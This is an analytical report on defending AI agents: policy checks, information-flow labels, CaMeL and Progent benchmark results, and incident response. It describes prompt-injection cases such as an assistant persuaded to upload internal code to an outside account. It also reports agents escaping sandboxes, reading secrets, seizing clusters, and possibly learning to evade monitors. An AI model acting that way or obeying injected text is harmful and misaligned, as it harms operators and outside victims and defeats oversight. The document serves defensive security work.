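A policy check compares each tool call with written rules before the call takes effect. The check runs outside the model, so the model can't override a refusal. The agencies stress that the check must happen at every call. In one of their scenarios, a customer support agent checks permissions only at startup. An attacker later compromises a scheduling component, uses the old authorisation to reach account-management functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

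Finally, the company can require approval for actions that are hard to undo. The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions when the stakes are moderate, and that a person also approve them when the stakes are high.

| Limit on the repository agent | Harm it stops | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | Use of a developer's access to other systems | Anything the agent's own account may do |
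| Access to one repository | Theft of the other 199 | Theft or sabotage of that one |
| Ten-minute credentials | Use of a stolen token the next day | Misuse by the agent itself, which keeps receiving new tokens |
| Approved destinations | Uploads to an unknown server | Uploads to an outsider's account on an approved service |
| Check of account and repository before each upload | Uploads to accounts the company doesn't own | Secrets in a public comment on the company's own repository |
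| Approval of releases and deletions | Unreviewed releases and lost history | Damage the reviewer fails to notice |

The agent could also make a subtly dangerous change to the code because a bug report recommended it. Editing code is its job, so only a careful reviewer or a good test would catch the change. Narisetty and colleagues add that limits on actions don't prevent harmful text, such as a misleading summary that a person then acts on.

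### Permitted actions that combine into harm

Mandiant's red team exploited one of the gaps in the table when it persuaded an assistant to copy internal repositories to an outside account on GitHub, an approved domain. The assistant was permitted to copy the repositories and to upload to GitHub, and the harm came from uploading what it had copied. A check that considers each call separately has no record linking the two.

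A company could look for suspicious combinations afterwards. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) recommends monitoring for illogical chains of tool use, and gives the example of an agent that opens a database and immediately calls an external API. But a customer service agent might do that whenever it looks up an order and asks the courier where the parcel is. To judge the sequence, an analyst has to know what is normal for that agent.

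Information-flow control instead attaches a label to each piece of data and carries the label along as the agent uses it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe labels that list who may read the data. If *R*(*x*) is the set of people who may read document *x*, a summary *z* of documents *x* and *y* gets the label

*R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*).

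If Ann, Bea and Carl may read one document and Bea, Carl and Dev may read the other, only Bea and Carl may read a summary of both. Before the agent sends anything, the system checks that every recipient is on the list of permitted readers. The owner of an outside GitHub account would not be on the list for internal code, so the upload would fail even though the domain was approved.

A second label records whether data is trustworthy. Anything derived even partly from an untrusted source is untrusted, and an agent that has read untrusted text needs approval for consequential actions. Kolluri and colleagues let data leave if the transfer passes either test. This allows an employee to deliberately send a document to a client who isn't on the document's list, but it relies on users being trustworthy. If Mandiant's testers posed as users, which Help Net Security's report doesn't make clear, such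 a system might have treated their story as a legitimate instruction and allowed the upload. A company with valuable code could require uploads to pass both tests, but it would then have to make exceptions by hand.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Under these rules, an agent that reads public bug reports would soon need approval for almost everything, because every later decision might depend on what a stranger wrote. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoids many of these approvals by dividing the work between two language models and an ordinary program.

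Suppose a developer asks an agent to run the tests for the file named in bug report 12. A privileged model sees the developer's request but not the report, and writes a plan to fetch the report, extract the file name and run the tests for that file. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the report and returns the name. A program called an interpreter carries out the plan, records where each value came from, and checks each tool call against a security policy before making it. A hidden instruction in the report might make the quarantined model return the wrong file name, but it can't add an upload to the plan, because the privileged model wrote the plan without seeing the report.

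Microsoft researchers built a more flexible system called FIDES. Its planner normally keeps untrusted text in a variable that it can pass to a tool without reading. The planner can read the text if the task requires it, but the system then treats the planner's later decisions as untrusted. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an extension of CaMeL to several cooperating agents. The extension sends trusted instructions and data from tools through separate channels so that the data never reaches the next planner as an instruction.

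These designs don't require a model that can recognise malicious text, which is a considerable advantage. Narisetty and colleagues report that attackers who adapted to 12 published defences broke most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Many of those defences relied on the model or a filter to resist bad instructions.

### The cost in completed tasks

The usual test of such defences is AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted injections. Narisetty and colleagues cite a published result in which CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded, but it processed nearly three times as much text. Kolluri and colleagues say defences of this kind can reduce the number of completed tasks by up to 30 per cent.

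AgentDojo favours designs that plan first, because few of its tasks require replanning. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing something new. They wrote 60 longer tasks in shopping, repository management and daily life, all of which require replanning and contain helpful instructions from third parties. One such instruction might be a line in a bug report about which version of a library to install before reproducing the fault. CaMeL and two other defences that depend on an initial plan suffered "severe utility drops" on these tasks.

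Defences designed to detect injections did no better. Two filters blocked so many helpful instructions that their agents completed almost no tasks. Both detection and enforced limits make an agent less useful whenever it needs to follow advice from an untrusted source and the defence can't distinguish good advice from bad.

Kolluri and colleagues think the usual comparison makes limits look worse than they are. An undefended agent in a benchmark acts freely, but many real products ask a person to approve every consequential action. They therefore counted only the tasks an agent could finish without approval. By this measure, good limits increase the work an agent can do unattended. With the model o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3 per cent of AgentDojo tasks, while FIDES finished 50.1 per cent. Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner is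 given the rules and tries to work within them, finished 59.1 per cent.

Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a piece of untrusted text. If an email contains ten jobs, the person approves the email once instead of each job separately. This should reduce fatigue, but it makes a mistake more serious, since a reviewer who overlooks one hidden instruction has authorised the agent to act on it. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that reviewers would stop every malicious action, and they left the design of the approval screen to future work.

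In a separate test on a simulated version of GitLab, a code-hosting service, attackers diverted an ordinary agent in 15 to 29 per cent of cases, depending on the model. They never diverted Prudentia. It also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent, because the injected text did not disrupt its work. However, the legitimate tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, neither of which required the agent to act on text written by strangers.

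Narisetty and colleagues measured harm and lost work on the same tasks for Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes and updates.

| Application | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, Progent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
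| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

In the banking tasks, Progent prevented nine tenths of the successful attacks without reducing the number of tasks completed. In the workspace tasks, which involved email and calendars, it halved the number of tasks completed and prevented no attacks, because the undefended agent had ignored every injection. Progent also made about 15 times as many model calls per task. When the researchers disguised the malicious action as a routine, already authorised step, the average attack success rate was only 2.6 per cent. They suspect that the disguise also made the agent less likely to obey.

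The test used eight user tasks per application and relied on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, both to run the agent and to write the rules. A better model might write rules that block less of the agent's useful work. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds this kind of security tool, and their results had not been peer reviewed.

### Objections and replies

Agents are often useful because they have broad access. An assistant that answers questions about any project must be able to read every project. The agencies suggest dividing functions among separate agents, with strict controls on what passes between them. For instance, one agent could read bug reports and another could change code, with neither able to do both. They also suggest widening each agent's access only as evaluations justify it. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured how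 such arrangements affect the work lost to enforcement. Balancing direct communication with isolation reduced the loss, but system design could recover only part of it.

Somebody also has to write the rules. *SPA* (2026) points out that detailed policies can express more than simple labels can, but the guarantee depends on each tool's policy being correct and complete. The repository tasks in AgentDyn involve 34 tools. If each policy had an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all 34 were right would be only about 71 per cent. Li and colleagues saw Progent's performance fall sharply on their tasks, and they blame the difficulty of assigning accurate policies to so many tools.

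Labels can also be wrong, because a user might paste a stranger's text into a request and the system would treat it as the user's own words. Huang and colleagues describe malicious instructions that stay dormant in an agent's long-term memory until a later event triggers them. Letting credentials expire doesn't remove these instructions, so the memory would have to keep the label that marks them as untrusted.

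Cunningham is therefore right that limits still depend on a judgement, though only about what access the work requires, not which steps the agent will take. If a rule is too narrow, the agent fails and its user complains, whereas a rule that is too broad causes no problems until somebody misuses it. Companies that adjust permissions mainly in response to complaints will therefore tend to broaden them.

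Even a well-written rule fails if the software that enforces it has a flaw. The NCSC warns that agents may discover such flaws and escape from a sandbox, and OpenAI's agents left their test environment in July. In 2025, Mandiant exploited a tool that a chatbot used and recovered the key the agent used to query service tickets. Anyone with that key could send queries directly and bypass any check built into the agent. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's own developers showed that attackers could extract information from the system indirectly, for example by causing an error.

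The agencies respond by recommending several overlapping controls. If three independent controls each had a 5 per cent chance of failing against an attack, all three would fail together about once in 8,000 attacks. If all three relied on one identity service that failed 1 per cent of the time, they would fail together about once in 100. The controls therefore need to be separate in practice. For example, the repository server could enforce its own permissions, and a proxy on another machine could restrict network access. The agencies also advise isolating agents so that they cannot write to the logs. These failure estimates are optimistic for an agent that keeps looking for another route, because it will find a permanent flaw more often than the chance of a single random failure would suggest.

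Limits also produce useful evidence when they block an action. A refused request breaks a rule that somebody wrote, whereas a statistical anomaly differs only from past behaviour. Because refusals don't depend on past behaviour, they are useful from an agent's first minute. The analyst can also investigate after the action has failed. The agencies advise prioritising denied actions for review, and Golumbeck's rule of stopping an agent that leaves its scope depends on the same signal.

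Harmless agents attempt forbidden actions too. Kolluri and colleagues ran their AgentDojo tests without attacks, and in most of the failed runs the agent repeatedly tried actions that broke the policy. So an alert for every refusal would recreate the queue of alerts that analysts already have. But some refusals are more informative than others. A coding agent might ask for a missing library in many ordinary tasks, but it would rarely have a reason to upload code to an account the company doesn't own. Analysts could investigate the upload immediately, and correct the agent's permissions if it keeps asking for the library.

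A hijacked agent that stays within its permissions produces no refusals. The NCSC does not treat limits as a substitute for observing agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes the NCSC's May 2026 advice that an agent whose actions a company cannot understand, monitor or contain "is not ready for deployment".

### An outsider's agent

A company can't impose these controls on an intruder's agent, so it can restrict only the accounts and systems that the intruder captures or tries to reach. An account with access to one repository is less useful to an intruder than one with access to 200, and a server that can connect only to approved destinations is harder to control from outside. At Hugging Face, tighter permissions on the shared administrator account would have prevented the agents' largest increase in access, but not the break-in.

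How much a limit helps against outsiders depends on where the company enforces it. A repository server that blocks a given token from deleting history blocks anyone who holds that token. But if only the software around the company's own agent enforces the limit, a thief can bypass it by using the stolen token to contact the server directly. CaMeL's separation of planning from reading is enforced in the software around the agent, so it protects the company's agent from strangers' text but doesn't restrict a stranger's agent.

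### Harm prevented and work lost

Whether limits are worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur, which benchmarks don't measure. In Narisetty and colleagues' messaging tasks, Progent prevented 47.5 successful attacks per 100 attacked runs but reduced the number of completed tasks by 26.7. If only one run in 1,000 met an attack, and the limits reduced completed tasks at the same rate on ordinary runs, about 560 completed tasks would be lost for each attack prevented. A company might accept that to protect its source code, but probably not to prevent a nuisance message in a team chat. On the banking figures, the company would lose no tasks, though it would pay for the extra model calls.

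A better test would use a company's real jobs, including some that require replanning or advice from strangers. Researchers would run the same agent with no limits, with each limit separately, with all the limits, with monitoring alone, and with limits and monitoring together. Every version would get the same amount of human attention, and real reviewers would decide what to approve. The attackers would know the rules, and some would use only permitted actions. For each version, the researchers would record what the attackers stole or damaged, how many jobs the agent finished, and how long those jobs took. They would then repeat the test with a different model and the same rules.

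If the limits prevented most of the harm while blocking little useful work, and still did so after the change of model, companies could rely mainly on them and use baselines as a supplement. If most of the remaining harm came through permitted actions, companies would need either flow rules strict enough to cover those actions or monitoring that could recognise their misuse. If the limits worked only when they also stopped most of the useful jobs, either the agent would be unsuitable for that work or the company would have to accept some risk it could neither block nor predict.

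## Whether response can keep pace and find the cause

Some harm will get past any set of limits, and responders then have to stop it and find its cause. A company can do one without the other. It might cut an agent off within seconds but never learn why the agent misbehaved, or it might fully reconstruct an intrusion, but only a week after the data was taken.

Robert Saul, who manages a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, calls the standard response life cycle "proven" in an abstract that NIST (2026) published for a workshop in May. But he thinks every phase needs rethinking when the asset under attack is something like an autonomous agent. *Preparing for AI-enabled incidents*, a commentary in SC Media, likewise advises companies to keep their playbooks but examine the assumptions behind them. Many plans assume there will be time to investigate, verify information and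 consult the right people.

### Three delays

A response involves three delays. Detection lasts from the first harmful action until a person or program has an alert good enough to act on. The decision then lasts until someone authorises a response, and action lasts until that response takes effect, for example when a stolen password stops working.

CISA had trouble with all three in May 2026, for reasons unrelated to AI agents. A security researcher had found keys to the agency's cloud systems in a public code repository. According to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026), nine notification emails went unanswered, and CISA learned of the leak on 15 May from a reporter. It then lost time because it had no response playbook for GitHub or cloud systems and had to write one during the incident. Replacing the keys also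 took longer than CISA expected because its systems were complex and connected to those of its partners.

Incidents from 2026 give some idea of how attackers' speed compares with defenders'.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Marimo intrusion, start to finish | About 69 minutes |
| ARTEX intrusions, first targeting to privileged access | Under 3 hours |
| Mandiant's cloud case, theft of thousands of credentials | Under 6 hours |
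| Hugging Face, agents' first command to control of several clusters | Under 13 hours |
| OpenAI, alert of 19 July to the first stopped runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Hugging Face, first files read to the agents' last recovered action | Over 2 days |

OpenAI's responders took nearly five times as long to begin stopping runs as the marimo intruder took to complete an entire intrusion. The comparison is rough because the attacks and responses happened on different networks and because companies tend to publish their most striking cases. The figures show that response can be slower than an attack, but they don't show how often this happens.

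Better sensors alone might not have saved Hugging Face much time, because nobody escalated the signals it already had. A faster decision would not have helped OpenAI on 27 June either, because its responders let the run continue.

Which step of a response to automate depends on how long each step takes. Suppose a company needs 40 minutes to detect an intrusion, 60 to decide what to do and 20 to act, while the intruder needs 69 minutes to finish. Software that carries out decisions in one minute reduces the total from 120 minutes to 101, which is still too slow. If software also makes the decision in one minute, the total falls to 42 minutes, with 27 to spare. Detection then accounts for 40 of the 42 minutes, and neither change shortens it. When an agent does harm through permitted actions that no rule covers, the company may not detect it until a customer complains.

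### Stopping an agent automatically

Craig Porter, an analyst at research firm Gartner, warns in TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* that an AI system may have made thousands of decisions by the time a team investigates. Help Net Security reports that Mandiant's runaway accounting agent, which ran up about $50,000 in charges with more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour, also disrupted active business transactions.

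The agent was therefore making at least 250 calls a minute, at roughly $3.30 each. Five minutes of triage would have cost the company about $4,200. If the loop had continued at the same rate for as long as OpenAI took to respond on 19 July, it would have cost nearly $280,000. If the agent normally made no more than 200 calls an hour, the company could have set a program to suspend it at 1,000 calls. The program would have acted after about four minutes, at a cost of $3,300, before anyone understood the loop.

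An automatic stop is easy to justify when it is so cheap. In general, let *q* be the alert precision, *H* the harm that would occur while the company waited for a person to decide, and *C* the cost of stopping something harmless. Acting automatically saves *H* in a share *q* of cases and costs *C* in the rest, so on average it is worthwhile when

*q* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If waiting an hour to act on a real alert costs $50,000 and mistakenly suspending the accounting agent costs $500 in late invoices, automatic suspension saves money if more than about 1 per cent of alerts are real. If the software instead shuts down the whole accounting system, and a mistake costs $200,000, more than 80 per cent of alerts must be real. If only 0.3 per cent are real, as in the earlier worked example with agents, a mistaken stop would have to cost less than about $150. Delaying a single payment or refusing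 the agent a new credential might cost that little. A call count five times the normal maximum should be a much more precise signal, so it could justify a stronger response.

*H* includes only harm that has yet to happen, so even an instant response saves nothing if the alert arrives after the last file has been copied. The calculation leaves out attackers who trigger a rule on purpose to make the company shut down its own systems. It is also a poor guide where one mistaken shutdown could be catastrophic, as in a hospital.

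US agencies favour automatic stops for agents under development. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with limited human supervision. The agencies call these "super intelligence" (SI) agents, using the Trump administration's term for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The guidance sets out ten practices, from preparation to public reporting. One is to write a policy with planned responses to defined scenarios and build the infrastructure to enforce it automatically. Developers should also be able to block, contain or terminate an agent rapidly.

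National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the agencies' proposal to shut down affected runs automatically and pause similar agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that shutdown policies should cover outages of the monitors and tampering with them. In a laboratory, a mistaken pause mostly delays research. But if a company pauses all 500 copies of a customer service agent on one alert, a mistake that would have cost $500 for one copy could cost $250,000. The reason to pause them all is that identical agents share weaknesses, so a web page that hijacked one could hijack the rest. The company could compromise by leaving the other copies running without the tool that the affected agent misused.

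Responders can choose such a narrow response only if they know which agents and tools the incident affected. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that organisations may suspend whole systems unnecessarily when they cannot establish the scope of an AI incident. Its framework therefore assesses both how well people can observe a system and how well they can contain it.

### More than one foothold

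Responders used to contain many incidents by disconnecting the infected computer. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop said this may not be enough for an agent that can use several tools and connected services. They discussed basing containment on what an agent is authorised to do, which means cutting off its access to every tool and service it can use.

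Suppose a bug report has hijacked the repository agent from the earlier example. The agent runs in a temporary sandbox, but it holds a token for the repository server, has permission to read an employee's messages, and has started two sub-agents with their own credentials. Deleting the sandbox leaves all of that access in place. If a scheduler starts a new run every five minutes, the next agent may read the same bug report and do the same thing.

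Responders should stop the agent's scheduler and sub-agents as well as its current run. They should block the agent at the systems it uses and revoke its tokens at the services that issued them. They also have to withdraw delegated access, such as an OAuth grant, which lets one program act in another on a user's behalf without the user's password. The grant may still work after the user's password is changed.

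Any secret the agent has read also needs replacing, even if there is no sign that the agent used it. In July, one of OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets. Replacing them by hand, at ten minutes each, would take one person about 20 eight-hour shifts. Automation would save a lot of time, provided the company knew which programs depended on each secret.

A company that runs AI agents can't cancel some of the credentials they use. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic summary of an article sponsored by the identity security company BeyondTrust, describes a leak at OpenCode, which runs a hosted service for coding agents. The leak exposed some users' keys for model providers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenCode said it affected 1.4 per cent of users, some of whom reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the account holder,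 who might not know about the leak, could cancel a key, and only with the provider that had issued it. BeyondTrust has an interest in selling identity controls, but any agent that stores other people's keys presents the same difficulty.

After cutting off access, responders have to find whatever the agent left behind. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga says this can include newly authorised applications, published software packages, code changes, notes for other agents, and webhooks, which automatically send data to another address when something happens.

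A fixed playbook is less reliable at this stage. Responders who recognise a family of malware can look in the places where it usually hides, but an agent may have found a new route, as OpenAI's agents did after the repair of 5 July. A playbook can instead have responders start from the agent's permissions and list every system its credentials could have reached. This doesn't require guessing what the agent did, but the list will miss any access gained through an unknown flaw.

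### What to preserve

Responders can destroy evidence when they stop an agent. Deleting its temporary sandbox is often the quickest way to end a run, but the sandbox may hold the only copy of the agent's working files. Where possible, responders should first cut the agent's network and tool access, then copy its state before shutting it down. If the agent is deleting a database, they may have to stop it at once and accept the loss of evidence.

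According to National Law Review, the October practices cover model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), intermediate versions, environments, network logs, and timestamped records of tool calls and written reasoning, including actions that the controls rejected. A company that rents a model from a provider doesn't have the weights, but it can record the exact model version and settings and require the provider by contract to preserve the rest.

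| What investigators want to know | Records they need | Who usually holds them |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent change? | Logs of the databases, repositories and services it used | The owners of those systems |
| Whose authority did it use? | Records of tokens, permissions and delegated access | Identity and cloud services |
| What had it read? | Instructions, retrieved documents, tool replies and memory | The agent's operator |
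| What was making the choices? | Model version, settings, tool descriptions and surrounding code | The operator and the model provider |
| What did it try and fail to do? | Refused calls and error messages | The policy check or network gateway |

The records also need a shared identifier that links each action to the request behind it. Lebanon24 reports that BeyondTrust's research found coding agents asked to run about 1.28 million commands over four weeks in response to some 132,000 prompts, nearly ten per prompt. Without such an identifier, an investigator who finds one suspicious command might have to guess which of several simultaneous tasks led to it.

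Keeping everything is risky because prompts and tool replies may contain customers' medical details or working passwords. The lawyers writing in National Law Review advise companies to reconcile these records with their privacy and deletion rules before an incident. Companies could keep full contents for a short time and preserve them longer only after an alert, but an incident that nobody noticed would then leave a thinner record.

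### Why a rerun may prove little

Engineers often find the cause of a software fault by repeating the steps that produced it. Participants in NIST's workshop warned that this is difficult with AI systems because they may give different outputs under similar conditions. Suppose an agent does the harmful thing in a share *p* of runs. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, investigators need about

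*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

independent runs. That is 299 runs if the behaviour occurs once in 100, and 2,995 if it occurs once in 1,000. One laboratory reported six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, according to Lebanon24. If the behaviour were equally rare when repeating a single task, investigators would need about 70,000 runs. Ten clean reruns therefore say very little about whether an agent is safe.

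Running the agent more times won't help if the conditions have changed. The provider may have updated the model, the malicious web page may have disappeared, and the responders will have revoked the credentials. Investigators can save the original tool replies and feed them to the agent again, but this works only until the agent does something it didn't do the first time, such as opening a different file. The investigators then have no recorded reply to give it and have to make one up.

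Reruns are more useful for comparing possible causes. Investigators could run the repository agent 200 times with the suspicious bug report and 200 times without it, in an isolated copy of the system. If it tried to upload code in 30 runs with the report and none without it, that would be strong evidence that the report could cause the uploads. They would still need to check the original records to confirm that the agent read the report before the real upload.

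Asking the agent for an explanation is easier but less reliable. The model answers by generating more text, which can be plausible without describing what caused the earlier action. If the attacker's instructions are still in its input, they may shape the answer too. A new session may have no record of the event. Reasoning the agent wrote at the time is better evidence than an explanation it gives later, but it still comes from the system under investigation.

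Logs from the affected system should take precedence when the accounts conflict. If the agent reports that it uploaded test results, but the repository server recorded a transfer of source code to an outside account, investigators should trust the server's log unless they have reason to think someone altered it. The Mitiga co-founder makes the same argument and wants these logs stored where the agent cannot reach them. But server logs don't record why a request was made, and if the agent was using an employee's login, they may not show whether the agent or the employee made it. At Hugging Face, investigators needed the agents' own logs to decode much of the disguised traffic. According to National Law Review, the October practices call for people to verify key facts and for cross-checks by models from a different family.

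Investigators usually ask what a human insider intended. For an agent, it is more practical to ask whether the action came from the operator's instructions, a stranger's text, the model's own choice of method or a fault in the surrounding software. Any of these could have caused the accounting agent's loop, and each would need a different repair. If a faulty tool kept reporting that a successful payment had failed, rewording the agent's instructions would do little good.

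### Returning the agent to work

Restoring a clean backup removes ordinary malware from a computer, but it may leave the cause of an agent's bad behavior in place. The bug report might still be in the queue, or the agent's long-term memory might contain a note with instructions to try again. Even without an attacker, the same model with the same tools may make the same choice again.

According to National Law Review, the agencies want several checks before a restart. The organisation should rebuild from verified versions of the model, code and tools, and confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work. It should then replay the recorded sequence of actions to see whether the strengthened controls would catch it. Unlike a rerun, this test doesn't depend on the agent choosing the same actions again. But passing it proves only that the controls catch a known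 route, so testers should also let an agent search for other routes in an isolated environment.

When an incident happens during training, recovery can make the problem worse. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor detects it leaving its environment, the model might learn to stay inside, or it might learn to leave in ways the monitor misses. The agencies recommend recovery procedures that neither reinforce the original behaviour nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect, though National Law Review's summary gives no method for this.

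### Timing a response

The UK's NCSC considers realistic simulations more useful than tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imaginary incident. The NCSC's chief technology officer for economy and society recommends rehearsing shutdowns, restarts and system rebuilds from backups, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance to Aid Incident Response and Recovery*. CISA might have discovered the missing playbook and the slow key replacement in such an exercise.

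To find out whether response keeps pace with agents, testers could attack the same company several times, sometimes with human attackers and sometimes with an agent. The on-call staff would not know the dates, and some attacks would begin on a Sunday. Testers would also hijack one of the company's own agents and send another into a costly loop. For each test, they would record when the first harmful action, the first usable alert and the containment decision occurred, when containment took effect, and how much damage had been done by each point. They would also count mistaken stops over several ordinary months, because an exercise that contains only attacks can't show how often automatic containment interrupts legitimate work.

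Average response time could mislead. If a company stops 50 attacks in one minute each and lets another run for two days, the average is under an hour, but nearly all the damage may come from the two-day attack. The company should compare the total damage under human and automatic containment, including the damage from stopping legitimate activity by mistake.

A separate test would measure whether investigators find the right cause. The testers know what they did, so they could give one team the full records, another only the affected systems' logs and a third only the agent's explanation, then check each team's answer against what actually happened. The results would show which records are worth their cost and privacy risk.

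Real incidents would provide more varied evidence if organisations published the same timestamps. The agencies ask developers to voluntarily report incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing among areas for future work. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update its main incident response guidance and may add a separate part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

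### Guidance for developers and victims

The October guidance centres on the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. In a footnote, NIST, NSA and CISA say they would treat actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, so an injection is not the primary cause of a control incident. They also distinguish control incidents, where the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, where a system or information is the target, though one event can be both.

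The distinction helps responders decide what to repair, but they often won't be able to make it during triage. If the repository agent uploads code to a stranger's account, the first alert may look the same whether the agent was following instructions in a bug report or chose the method itself. Responders should revoke its access in either case and classify the incident once they have the records.

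The Mitiga co-founder objects that the guidance serves the laboratories better than their victims. By his count, four laboratories disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, and about half reached an outside party. He complains that the monitoring practices cover the model, its surrounding software, the host and the network, but leave out identities and access tokens. Under the guidance, a laboratory revokes only the credentials it controls, so the victim has to find and revoke the others.

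His company has an interest in the subject, and the agencies say they wrote mainly for developers. They do want developers to notify affected parties, including those whose systems an agent used on the way to its target, and to share timelines and transcripts with those parties' responders. CISA and the NSA had also helped the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) write its guidance for organisations that adopt agents, which covers identities and credentials. But an outside victim may have no agents and no contract with the laboratory, so it depends on the laboratory to notice the incident and get in touch.

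Detecting, disclosing or confirming an incident may take months. The Mitiga co-founder writes that a false tip from an Anthropic model to police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days, that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach of three companies by its Gemini model. These figures measure different delays, and they would need checking against the laboratories' own incident reports before being treated as established. In the better documented Hugging Face case, nine days passed between the agents' first command on the company's servers and the discovery of whose agents they were.

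If the longer delays are accurate, many victims will learn of a breach too late to investigate it properly. The Mitiga co-founder says companies typically keep logs for 90 days. A company that learned of a breach after 84 days would have six days to save the logs from the day it began, and one that learned after four months would have lost those logs about a month earlier. Keeping the logs of sensitive systems for 180 days would cover either delay.
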